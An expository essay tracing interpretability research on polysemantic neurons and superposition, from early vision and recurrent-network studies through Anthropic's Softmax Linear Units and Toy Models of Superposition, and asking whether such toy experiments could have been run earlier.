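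The car circuit could not show what share of neurons are polysemantic. A team that inspects 500 neurons at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one polysemantic neuron even if only 1% of neurons are polysemantic, and is practically certain to find one if half of them are. Finding a single case is therefore about as likely under either assumption, so it is weak evidence about how common such neurons are. The curve detectors are similarly weak evidence about how common clean neurons are, because a team that looks for clean neurons will find some in almost any network that has them.

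### What a reader could conclude in early 2020

A careful reader of this literature in March 2020 could be sure that some neurons in image classifiers were polysemantic. The reader could also be confident that neurons were much better places to look for features than random directions, so a plan built around neurons was reasonable.

Superposition was the best explanation of the car circuit, but not yet of polysemantic neurons in general. The support for it consisted of one well-traced case, a counting argument and the mathematics of nearly perpendicular directions. Rotation was still a serious alternative. The cautious wording of *Zoom In* on this point suited the evidence.

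Even in vision networks, it was unclear how many neurons were polysemantic. The closest thing to a count came from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where raters had confirmed the descriptions of 76% of neurons. This figure didn't establish how many were monosemantic or polysemantic, because a confirmed neuron could have a second meaning, and an unconfirmed one might have a single meaning that nobody had described correctly.

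A more direct count appeared three months later in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which described each neuron by a logical formula instead of one label. Their program started with single concepts, joined them with AND, OR and NOT, and kept the ten formulas that best matched the regions where the neuron was most active. It repeated this until the formulas contained ten concepts. The old method had labelled one neuron "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

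They applied this to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to classify scenes, and inspected a random 128 of the layer's 512 neurons. They judged that 88 neurons (69%) had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic. Even if every judgement was right, with a sample of this size the polysemantic share of the whole layer could plausibly be anywhere between 23% and 39%.

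Some neurons were hard to judge. Mu and Andreas counted one with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as meaningful because all three have vertical rails, a concept for which they had no label. They placed 28 neurons in this category, where the listed concepts had no obvious connection but the images did. The count of polysemantic neurons would have been higher with a stricter judge, and might have been lower with one who noticed more such connections.

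The formulas were also far from complete. Their average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, so even the longer formulas overlapped with the neuron on only about a tenth of the area that either covered. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, later pointed out that the method describes only a neuron's highest activations. It would therefore miss the meanings that superposition would often add at lower activations, as with the car that raises each dog neuron by 0.25. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) adds that the search may not find the best formula.

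The 31% figure could therefore be too high or too low, but it would have been useful to planners. It was compatible with the impression in *Zoom In* that neurons are typically understandable, but far too high to treat polysemantic neurons as rare exceptions. Optimism about single neurons also remained respectable. In September 2020, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reported many interpretable neurons in state-of-the-art vision models, while describing better disentangled training as an open problem.

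Researchers could have made such a count earlier. Mu and Andreas used the labelled images that Bau and colleagues had released in 2017, and the decisive step was having people inspect 128 neurons and judge each one. The count would have covered one layer of an image classifier, and nothing in the vision literature showed whether the proportion would be similar in a language model.

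## Single neurons in language models before the 2022 toy model

Before 2022, several groups had also studied individual neurons in language models. Their earliest results were encouraging. Later results contained warnings, but these were easy to miss or mistake for something else.

### Clean cells in recurrent networks

Until about 2018, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which process a text piece by piece and carry a memory from each step to the next. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. Their main design, the LSTM, has a memory made of separate cells. At each step, the network computes how much of each cell's old value to keep and how much new information to add. Because these updates act on each cell separately,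 the cells form a privileged basis.

Several cells had obvious functions. One tracked line length, with an activation that started high after each line break and fell with every character. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if", and another rose with the indentation of the code. The training method could not directly detect connections between characters more than 100 positions apart, but the quotation cell still tracked a quotation about 230 characters long, apparently by generalizing from shorter ones.

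Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a more abstract example, a unit that tracked sentiment. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, again only to predict the next character. When they used the network's memory to classify film reviews as positive or negative, this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together. Fixing the unit at a positive value while the network wrote text produced favourable reviews, and fixing it at a negative value produced unfavourable ones, though some of these included a kind sentence.

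Radford and colleagues, who studied a language model, said that such "disentangled" features appear when a model has enough capacity, data and computing time. This agreed with Olah's 2019 expectation that stronger models would have crisper concepts.

The accuracy figures show that information about sentiment was concentrated in one unit, but not that the unit responded only to sentiment. If it had also responded to product codes, a test on film reviews would not have revealed this. One clean unit is also too little evidence to estimate how clean the other 4,095 were. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) warned that it is hard to draw definite or quantitative conclusions from individual cells, and that studying them becomes less useful as networks get larger.

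### Three or four patterns per neuron

A transformer's neurons with a privileged basis are in its feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that feed-forward layers contain two thirds of a transformer's parameters, although most research had concentrated on attention. The study used a model with 16 feed-forward layers of 4,096 neurons each, trained on Wikipedia articles.

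"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2021) examined ten randomly chosen neurons from each layer, 160 in total. For each neuron, the study identified the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In each layer, between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one of these patterns.

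The average of 3.6 patterns overstates how many unrelated features each neuron had, and so how polysemantic it was, because the patterns could be related. In the one example that Geva and colleagues print in full, 21 of the 25 sentence beginnings end with the word "press", and four concern the press or news. These closely connected patterns count as two.

It may also understate the number, because it covers only the strongest activations. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. The training text had over 100 million tokens, so a neuron active on a tenth of them would have activated about ten million times, and the students saw only the top 25.

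The number of active neurons was a clue that features might be in superposition. If each neuron represented one feature that occurs in one input in a thousand, about four of the 4,096 neurons would be active at a time, not 400 to 2,000. The clue was not decisive, because many of the activations may have been too weak to matter, and some neurons may represent common features. But the layer's predictions also seemed to come from combinations of neurons. In at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from that of every individual neuron.

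Geva and colleagues presented the patterns as encouraging because people could recognise them. They could have estimated how common polysemantic neurons were by also asking the students whether each neuron's patterns were related to each other.

### A meaning that changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave the most explicit warning four months later, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took BERT's final vector for each of 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each of the vector's 768 coordinates, which they called neurons, they could then list the ten sentences with the highest values in each source.

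The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets, although the neuron seemed easy to interpret. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for 25 random neurons and 33 random directions, and in 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sets. Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

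They explained this mainly by the geometry of BERT's representations. BERT places similar sentences close together, and sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space. The highest-scoring sentences in any direction lie at the edge of that region, where they are often neighbours and so have something in common. In another source, the highest-scoring sentences in the same direction lie at a different edge and share a different theme. A neuron can therefore appear to have a clear meaning in each source even if it represents none of these themes.

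Some meanings did hold across sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues tracked 915 words that were common in all four. For 1.9% of the possible neuron-word pairs, or about 17 words per neuron, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's value in every source. This is far more than chance would produce. They thought that each direction they had examined probably lined up with several concepts.

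The "neurons" in this result were coordinates of an embedding, which has no privileged basis, so the result doesn't prove that neurons in language models are polysemantic. Random directions in an embedding should do about as well as its coordinates, and they did. In image classifiers, by contrast, Bau and colleagues had found that randomly rotating the neurons' axes removed 80% of the concepts they matched. The two results may differ because of the kind of layer studied rather than because of language.

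The study was better evidence about method, because it showed that the top examples from one body of text cannot establish that a neuron has a single meaning. That limitation applied to the sentiment unit, which Radford and colleagues had tested on reviews, and to the feed-forward neurons that Geva and colleagues had tested on Wikipedia.

### The first count in feed-forward layers

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021) mostly left out feed-forward layers and analysed small transformers that had only attention layers. This was partly because attention heads posed problems that earlier work on image networks had not faced, and partly because the researchers had so far "simply had much less success" in understanding feed-forward layers.

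It plainly admitted the difficulty, but it came at the very end of the period and gave no figure. Other groups may have had the same trouble earlier without publishing it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Softmax Linear Units* that some researchers had told them of similar trouble interpreting feed-forward neurons, and add that negative results often go unpublished. A planner who relied on published papers would have read about the sentiment unit but not about these failures.

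*Softmax Linear Units*, published in June 2022, estimated what share of neurons were interpretable. Elhage and colleagues drew 60 random neurons from each of five ordinary transformers with one to 64 layers. Three of the researchers spent one to two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They called it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. About 35% of neurons passed in the models with up to 40 layers, and 33% passed in the largest model, which had about 50 billion parameters.

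Roughly two thirds of the neurons therefore failed, but not all were necessarily polysemantic, since some may have had one meaning that nobody recognised in two minutes. The result also depended on the judge, as the strictest of the three accepted about 20% of neurons and the other two about 40%. With 60 neurons per model, each figure could also be off by about 12 percentage points by chance.

A neuron could also pass the test and still have several meanings. The "press" neuron that Geva and colleagues described would have passed, because 21 of its 25 top examples, or 84%, fit one rule. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the test, because they thought a neuron's strongest activations were a poor guide to whether it has one meaning overall.

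In the closest comparable count for vision, Mu and Andreas judged 69% of neurons in one layer of an image classifier to be meaningful. That is about twice the share in the language models, but Mu and Andreas used a looser standard that accepted any sensible combination of concepts. The comparison suggests that language models had a smaller share of meaningful neurons, but the size of the difference is unclear.

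The count also bears on Olah's 2021 question of whether polysemanticity fades as networks grow. The share of interpretable neurons hardly changed between a one-layer model and one with 50 billion parameters. The count could have missed some improvement, because larger models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise. Even so, these figures don't support the hope that growth alone would solve the problem.

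Someone could have made such a count earlier, and it was among the easiest to obtain of all the evidence missing before 2022. Judging 60 neurons at two minutes each takes two hours. Geva and colleagues worked with a publicly available model from 2019 and had collected the top examples for 160 neurons by 2020. Olah's plan to inspect every neuron also gave a reason to make the count. A count in 2019 or 2020 would probably have given a similar figure, because the share was about the same even in the smallest model.

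### What happened when neurons could not share

The main purpose of the 2022 paper was to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the activation function, the nonlinear function in each feed-forward layer. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value x by exp(x) and divides the result by the sum of exp(x) over all the neurons in the layer. In a layer of four neurons, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost the same, while the values (1, 1, 1, 1) each fall to 0.25. SoLU therefore shrinks a feature spread over several neurons but largely preserves a feature that has its own neuron.

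This seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard overall size, and performance recovered almost completely. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the 64-layer model, the share was only 42%, compared with 33%.

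When no neuron is strongly active, the rescaling enlarges the small activations that SoLU has just reduced, so a feature spread over many neurons can still reach the next layer. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the rescaling than before it. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which.

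Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably made some features easier to see by hiding others, which might then be harder to find than in an ordinary model. An auditor who looked only at the cleaner neurons could wrongly believe they accounted for everything. So training networks without polysemantic neurons, one of the two remedies *Zoom In* had suggested in 2020, had proved hard to do without losing performance.

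The experiment also gave some support to superposition as the cause, because performance fell when the network could not easily represent several features with the same neurons and recovered when it could again. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real evidence for superposition over rival explanations, though circumstantial. They had originally added the normalisation because they thought it might fix the scale of the activations and help training, and those effects could account for part of the recovery.

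### Why rare features favour sharing

The rarity of features in language models is a reason to expect more superposition in them. Suppose each feature is present in a share p of inputs, independently of the others. Giving one more feature a direction helps whenever that feature is present, which happens with frequency p. If the next layer can filter out weak signals, the extra feature does harm mostly when it occurs together with a feature whose direction overlaps with its own, which happens with frequency p² for each such feature. The benefit is therefore 1/p times as frequent as the harm from any one overlapping feature, or 100 times if p is one in a hundred and a million times if p is one in a million.

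A privileged basis encourages features to align with individual neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues argued that large enough gains from sharing neurons among features outweigh this tendency, and that only especially important features might keep dedicated neurons.

Language seems to provide the right conditions for superposition, with many features that each appear rarely. An image classifier trained on ImageNet has to distinguish 1,000 classes, and many of its simpler features, such as curves, appear in most pictures. A language model has to predict the next word on any subject that its training text covers. Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and for the sign "<" in Python code, chat logs and web pages. If a model found it useful to recognise 10,000 words in each of ten languages, those alone would be 100,000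 features, each absent from nearly all text. That is about 24 features for every neuron in one layer of the model that Geva and colleagues studied.

The argument also helps explain the early successes. Nearly every product review expresses an opinion, and indentation matters throughout a program. Common, important features like these are the most likely to get their own neurons, even in a network that otherwise relies on superposition, so the best-known clean neurons were a poor guide to the rest.

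The argument is limited because a model may not learn a very rare feature at all. Such a feature is easy to store but also contributes little to the model's score in training. The argument also doesn't imply that image networks are easy to understand. In a later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Adam Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks classify handwritten digits. They had chosen that problem because they expected it to be easier than language models.

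Most of the argument was available before 2022. The sparsity condition was published in 1986, and Fong and Vedaldi made the counting argument in 2018. Linguists had known since the 1930s that most distinct words in a large body of text are rare. The remaining step was to conclude that language models would have more polysemantic neurons than image classifiers.

Olah did not take that step in the plans of 2019 to 2021. He came closest in August 2021, when he compared small models with large ones rather than language models with vision models. Someone else may have published the comparison between language and vision before 2022. A careful reader could still have inferred that language models were at greater risk. That reader could not have predicted that two thirds of their neurons would fail a quick inspection, because nobody knew how much the privileged basis would offset that risk.

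### The discovery as Amodei remembers it

Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic with Olah and others, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the team turned to language models in 2021 and immediately found some basic mechanisms, such as copying, and some interpretable neurons. But they "quickly discovered" that the "vast majority" of neurons were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. They also realised that the models probably contained billions of concepts, and the difficulty blocked progress for a while.

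Documents from the time support the outline. The team found attention easier to explain than feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues also report in *Softmax Linear Units* that they had made very little progress on the first feed-forward layer of any model, despite significant effort. "Vast majority" is somewhat stronger than the 65% of neurons that failed their test, but it fits the 80% that the strictest judge failed, and the test was lenient about weak activations.

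The speed of the discovery is harder to confirm. In August 2021 Olah was optimistic about language models, and that October he still ranked polysemanticity below scaling. Nothing he had published by then shows that the team had realised the extent of the problem. The team may have made the discovery in the last months of the year, or may have recognised its importance only gradually.

Amodei also presents the explanation as part of the discovery, writing that the team called the phenomenon superposition and that models use it to express more concepts than they have neurons. *Zoom In* already contained the word and the hypothesis in March 2020. In June 2022, *Softmax Linear Units* still described superposition as a hypothesis with little evidence, which researchers often preferred because it seemed more intuitive than the alternatives. Amodei helped draft that paper and was one of the three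 people who judged its neurons.

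## Toy models: what they showed and whether they could have been built earlier

By June 2022, Anthropic's researchers had only circumstantial evidence for superposition in language models, partly because nobody knew which features those models had. Three months later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. They could then see how each network represented those features. Their first network had only 120 parameters, so it is reasonable to ask why nobody in interpretability had run such an experiment years earlier.

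### A network that has to compress its features

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is present with probability p, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a layer with only m dimensions, fewer than n, and then reconstruct the list from that layer:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Each column is one feature's direction, so h is the sum of the present features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each feature's direction, which is how the next layer read off the car, the dog and the clock in the first section's example. The list b adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

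Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ represents how much feature i would help a real network with its task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to an image classifier that tells dog breeds apart.

*Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory blog post, gives the reason for reconstructing the input with Wᵀ instead of a separately learned table. If the features' directions all had length 1 and were exactly perpendicular, Wᵀ would recover the input perfectly, so it should do well when they are nearly perpendicular. Using Wᵀ also makes the result easy to inspect, because the diagonal of the table WᵀW shows how strongly the network represents each feature, and the other entries show how much each pair of features overlaps.

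The first experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and always output the average value for the other 15. A comparison network without the ReLU did the same however rare the features were. With the ReLU, the network began to represent more than five features as they became rarer. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the most important ones joined last. At the highest sparsity, every represented feature was in superposition. With 80 features and 20 dimensions, the pattern was essentially the same.

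An even smaller network, with five features in two dimensions, showed how rare features had to be for superposition to appear. When the features were always present, the network represented two of them. When each was present in 20% of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it represented all five, as directions forming a pentagon.

To explain why the ReLU matters, Elhage and colleagues adapted a 2014 analysis of networks without nonlinear functions by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli. For such a network, the loss is roughly

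Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without a nonlinear function, it is never worth representing more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes this because it makes negative overlaps harmless when only one feature is present, as in the example of the car, the dog and the clock. A negative constant in b does the same for small positive overlaps by pushing those readings below zero too.

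Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As long as features greatly outnumbered dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network represented, so features per dimension depended on how sparse the features were, not on the network's size. Olah had asked in 2021 whether polysemanticity fades as networks grow. In the toy model, adding dimensions alone does not reduce superposition while many useful features remain unrepresented.

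### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single dimension, and one can work out its losses by hand. If the features' directions are 1 and −1, and b is zero, the dimension holds x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is present, the network recovers both values correctly. When both are present, it outputs the difference between their strengths for the stronger feature and zero for the weaker one, so both errors equal the weaker feature's strength. The strengths are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the square of the smaller one averages 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6, or p²/3.

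The alternative is to keep one feature and always guess the average value of the other, which is p/2. The kept feature has no error. The other has an expected squared error equal to its variance, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension is better when p²/3 is smaller than p/3 − p²/4, which happens when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

| Probability p that a feature is present | Loss if the two features share | Loss if the network keeps one |
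|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.57 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Without sharing, the loss is about 19 times as large as with sharing at p = 0.05, and about 99 times as large at p = 0.01. For rare features the ratio is close to 1/p, which is consistent with the previous section's estimate of how the benefit of an extra feature compares with the harm.

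Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying p from 1 down to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The second feature either was ignored, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes were fairly sharp, so they called this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who commented on the paper, solved a version of this case without the constants b. He found that when both features are common and important, the network can also give them the same direction and read each as the average of the two. With equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature and guessing the other, so this outcome doesn't change the comparison above. McGrath also found that the best weights can shift gradually as sparsity changes. Because training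 can fine-tune the weights and constants in this way, the boundary for a trained network may not be exactly 4/7.

### Networks with neurons

None of these networks has a privileged basis, so they show superposition but not polysemantic neurons. To get neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the middle layer. They trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features had their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. At 8% and below, all five neurons were polysemantic.

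These networks had a weakness, however. Copying the input doesn't require a nonlinear function in the middle layer, so training tended to find weights that made it irrelevant. Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to a task that does require one, computing the absolute value of every feature. Features could now be negative, with strengths between −1 and 1, and the network had separate tables of weights for the two steps:

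h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly. One responds when the feature is positive and the other when it is negative, and the output adds the two responses. With this method, 40 neurons can handle only 20 of the 100 features. The method the networks used depended on how rare the features were.

| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons in the trained network |
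|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | All monosemantic |
| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A few highly polysemantic, for features of low importance |
| 0.01 | More polysemantic neurons |
| 0.003 | Polysemantic neurons with more features each |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

The networks were therefore computing with features in superposition, not only storing them. Elhage and colleagues worked out one way this happens in a network with limited superposition. A neuron receives one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −0.5, and feeds their respective outputs with weights 0.5 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so the first output is correctly 1, but the second receives 4 when it should be 0. If instead the second feature is −1, the activation is 0.5, so the second output is correctly 1 and the first receives only 0.25. Nearly all the interference runs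 from the first feature to the second output, and another neuron can cancel it by strongly inhibiting that output.

Many neurons in the toy networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations came from its main feature, and the other features appeared only at lower levels. This matched what Anthropic's team had seen in language models, where neurons often seemed to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. The toy networks also had monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, as real networks do. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, which fits the toy results if high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges.

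These similarities are encouraging, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks. They expected the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to generalise but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. The evidence from neurons is also indirect, because a rotated code could produce a similar mixture.

### Easy to repeat, and nearly built in 2018

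The experiments were easy to repeat. Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and three groups reproduced parts of the work with their own code, written from an early draft. The groups were McGrath; Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation; and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI. Wu and Mossing reported that it took "very little fuss". Sachan said that the boundaries between the outcomes looked quite different with other activation functions.

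The replicators knew what to build, but engineers had already built a very similar network for another purpose. Wu, Dimakis and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and Google Research, wanted to compress sparse data into as few measurements as possible and still recover it (*Learning a Compressed Sensing Measurement Matrix via Gradient Unrolling*, 2018). Engineers usually compressed such data with random weights, but Wu and colleagues trained a network to find better ones.

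They compared their main design, which decoded the measurements in several steps, with a simple network whose output was ReLU(BᵀAx), where A compresses the data and B reconstructs it. The toy model differs only in using A for both steps and adding the constants b. They trained the simple network on artificial sparse data with nonzero values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as Elhage and colleagues later did. On a real data set, they also tried their main design without the decoding steps. According to their equations, that leaves ReLU(AᵀAx), which is the toy model without b. Training took a few minutes on one graphics card for the smaller data sets.

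One of their side experiments is even closer to the later work. They generated lists of 100 numbers in which five of the first 20 were nonzero and the rest were zero, and trained their main network to compress the lists into ten dimensions. When they plotted the length of each column of A, the large weights were concentrated in the 20 columns for numbers that could be nonzero. Elhage and colleagues used the same measure, the length of a feature's column, to tell which features a network represented. The 2018 network was almost certainly using superposition, because it represented 20 features in ten dimensions. Wu and colleagues also remarked that one can view every column as the embedding of a feature.

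Their field took for granted that a long, sparse list of numbers fits into few measurements, so they did not present this as a discovery about neural networks. They wanted to know how few measurements were enough. They counted a list as recovered only if the error was below 10⁻¹⁰, and the simple network never met that standard. Even their main network's own decoder was far less accurate than a solver. On one artificial data set with 50 measurements, the decoder left an error of 0.118 on inputs with norm 1, while a solver using the same measurements left about 10⁻¹⁵. In 2018 they therefore treated a rough reconstruction with some interference as a poor baseline, though it became the central result in 2022.

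They did show that rough reconstruction can be useful. In one application, they compressed 30,938 possible document labels into 75 dimensions, more than 400 labels per dimension. A typical document had about 19 labels, and the system's top-ranked label was correct for about 86% of test documents. A few common labels may account for much of this score, so it doesn't show that the network represented all 30,938 well.

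The computing power and software available in 2018 were therefore enough to build a toy model, and artificial data with sparse features was already routine in compressed sensing. But Wu and colleagues had no reason to study how the features were arranged or how the arrangement changed with sparsity. Interpretability researchers had such a reason, but apparently did not know of the experiment or did not see its relevance. Researchers from the two fields did talk in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues discussed their results with Alex Dimakis, one of Wu's co-authors on the 2018 paper.

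### The toy test that Wei Dai proposed

In November 2019, Wei Dai commented on evhub's post about Olah's views. He asked whether one could test Olah's plan by taking a toy model of, say, 100 neurons that solves a toy problem and trying to turn it into readable code, and if not, what the earliest meaningful test would be. Gabriel Goh answered that Olah's team was doing this with "a fairly sophisticated vision model" and making progress.

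In another comment, Olah said that his first three or so years of trying to understand networks had involved many false starts, and he named "visualizing really small networks" as one of the dead ends. He had made far more progress with large image classifiers, so it was reasonable to continue with them rather than return to tiny ones.

Dai was asking about readable code, and his test might not have revealed superposition. If a network learns from real data, such as handwritten digits, nobody knows its true features, however few neurons it has. A researcher who found mixed neurons in a 100-neuron network would have found them as hard to explain as those in InceptionV1. The 2022 experiments worked because the networks were small and the features were known.

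Dai's test could still have warned the team how much work a full explanation would take. If they had spent months on 100 neurons without a complete explanation, that would have been a bad sign for networks with millions. But Olah's 2019 curve predicted that weak models would be confusing and stronger ones clearer, so the team could easily have dismissed such a failure. Only a toy model in which more neurons did not help, such as the one with 400 features, could have provided evidence against that prediction.

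Other small-network research did not point clearly towards the 2022 experiment either. In 2014 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues trained small networks to keep several words active at once, and the networks learned selective units, each representing one letter or word. This result fits the toy model, in which features that often occur together get their own neurons, but at the time it was easier to read as evidence that networks naturally form dedicated neurons.

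In *Superposition of many models into one* (2019), Brian Cheung and colleagues asked whether one set of weights can hold several independent models, which might keep a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones. Elhage and colleagues describe this as superposition of models rather than features, and as a separate origin of the idea. Bruno Olshausen, a coauthor of the 2019 paper, already had most of the ideas needed for a toy model of features from his work on sparse coding and word embeddings, but he and his colleagues were working on a different problem.

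The case for an earlier toy model becomes much stronger after March 2020, when *Zoom In* published a hypothesis that practically describes the experiment. A researcher would generate features that rarely occur together, give a network too few neurons for them, and see whether the features share neurons. A toy model could have shown in an afternoon or a few weeks that training can produce the arrangement the hypothesis requires, but the published test came 30 months later. The 2022 paper's contribution statement credits Olah, who had earlier given up on very small networks, with suggesting the toy model.

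The case is weaker before 2020. A researcher in 2018 could have run the experiment, but would first have had to combine Goh's sparse directions, the mixed cat-and-car neuron and compressed sensing into one hypothesis. All three were in published work, but so were many other ideas that someone could have tested in an afternoon.

### Sharing from need and sharing by accident

An early toy model would have settled whether ordinary training can produce superposition. Compressed sensing had shown only that good codes exist, and the true features of word embeddings were unknown. A toy model would also have made superposition a more credible cause of polysemantic neurons, but it could not have shown that superposition caused the ones in InceptionV1.

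An earlier toy model would have suggested further tests. In a network with superposition, an attacker can make small changes to many unrelated features that add up through their overlaps and disturb the reading of one important feature. "Toy Models of Superposition" reported that, as superposition formed, its networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. If the same thing happens in image classifiers, those trained to resist attacks should have neurons that respond to fewer unrelated features, and should perform somewhat worse. Researchers had such classifiers by 2020 and could have checked. This vulnerability also has good explanations that don't involve superposition, so a positive result would have supported the presence of superposition in image classifiers without proving it.

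Toy models of other kinds help to separate the possible causes. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network divides its limited dimensions among features. They defined a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it takes up:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2. In the triangle of car, dog and clock, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

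Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that adds up the squares of its features, weighted by importance, and has fewer neurons than features. They proved that how the network represents features depends on their kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. At or below 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of medium importance share dimensions, while the most important ones keep their own and the network ignores the least important.

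Features share dimensions when their importance lies within a range that spans a factor of (k − 1)/2, where k is their kurtosis. A feature that appears with probability p, always at the same strength and with a random sign, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing is possible when p is below 1/3. The range spans a factor of 9.5 at p = 0.05 and about 500 at p = 0.001, so at the lower probability only features of exceptional importance would have their own dimension.

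"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" (Scherlis et al.) confirmed, for a second kind of network, that rare features share dimensions when there are too few of them. It did not compare this shortage with other causes of polysemantic neurons. It mentioned one, rotation, but did not study it.

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found polysemantic neurons without such a shortage, which suggests another cause. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), they showed that a network's initial weights can place a neuron close to several concepts. This could easily happen by chance. If 100 features each settled at random in one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would remain free.

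The distinction matters for the hope, expressed in *Zoom In*, of training networks without polysemantic neurons. A better training method might separate neurons that are mixed by accident without any loss of performance, but if they are mixed because features outnumber dimensions, separating them means giving up features. A team that had built only the first kind of toy model in 2020 might have become too confident that every mixed neuron was due to superposition. Telling the two causes apart required experiments on real networks. In 2022, performance fell when Anthropic's team discouraged features from sharing neurons, which was early evidence that at least some of the sharing was useful.

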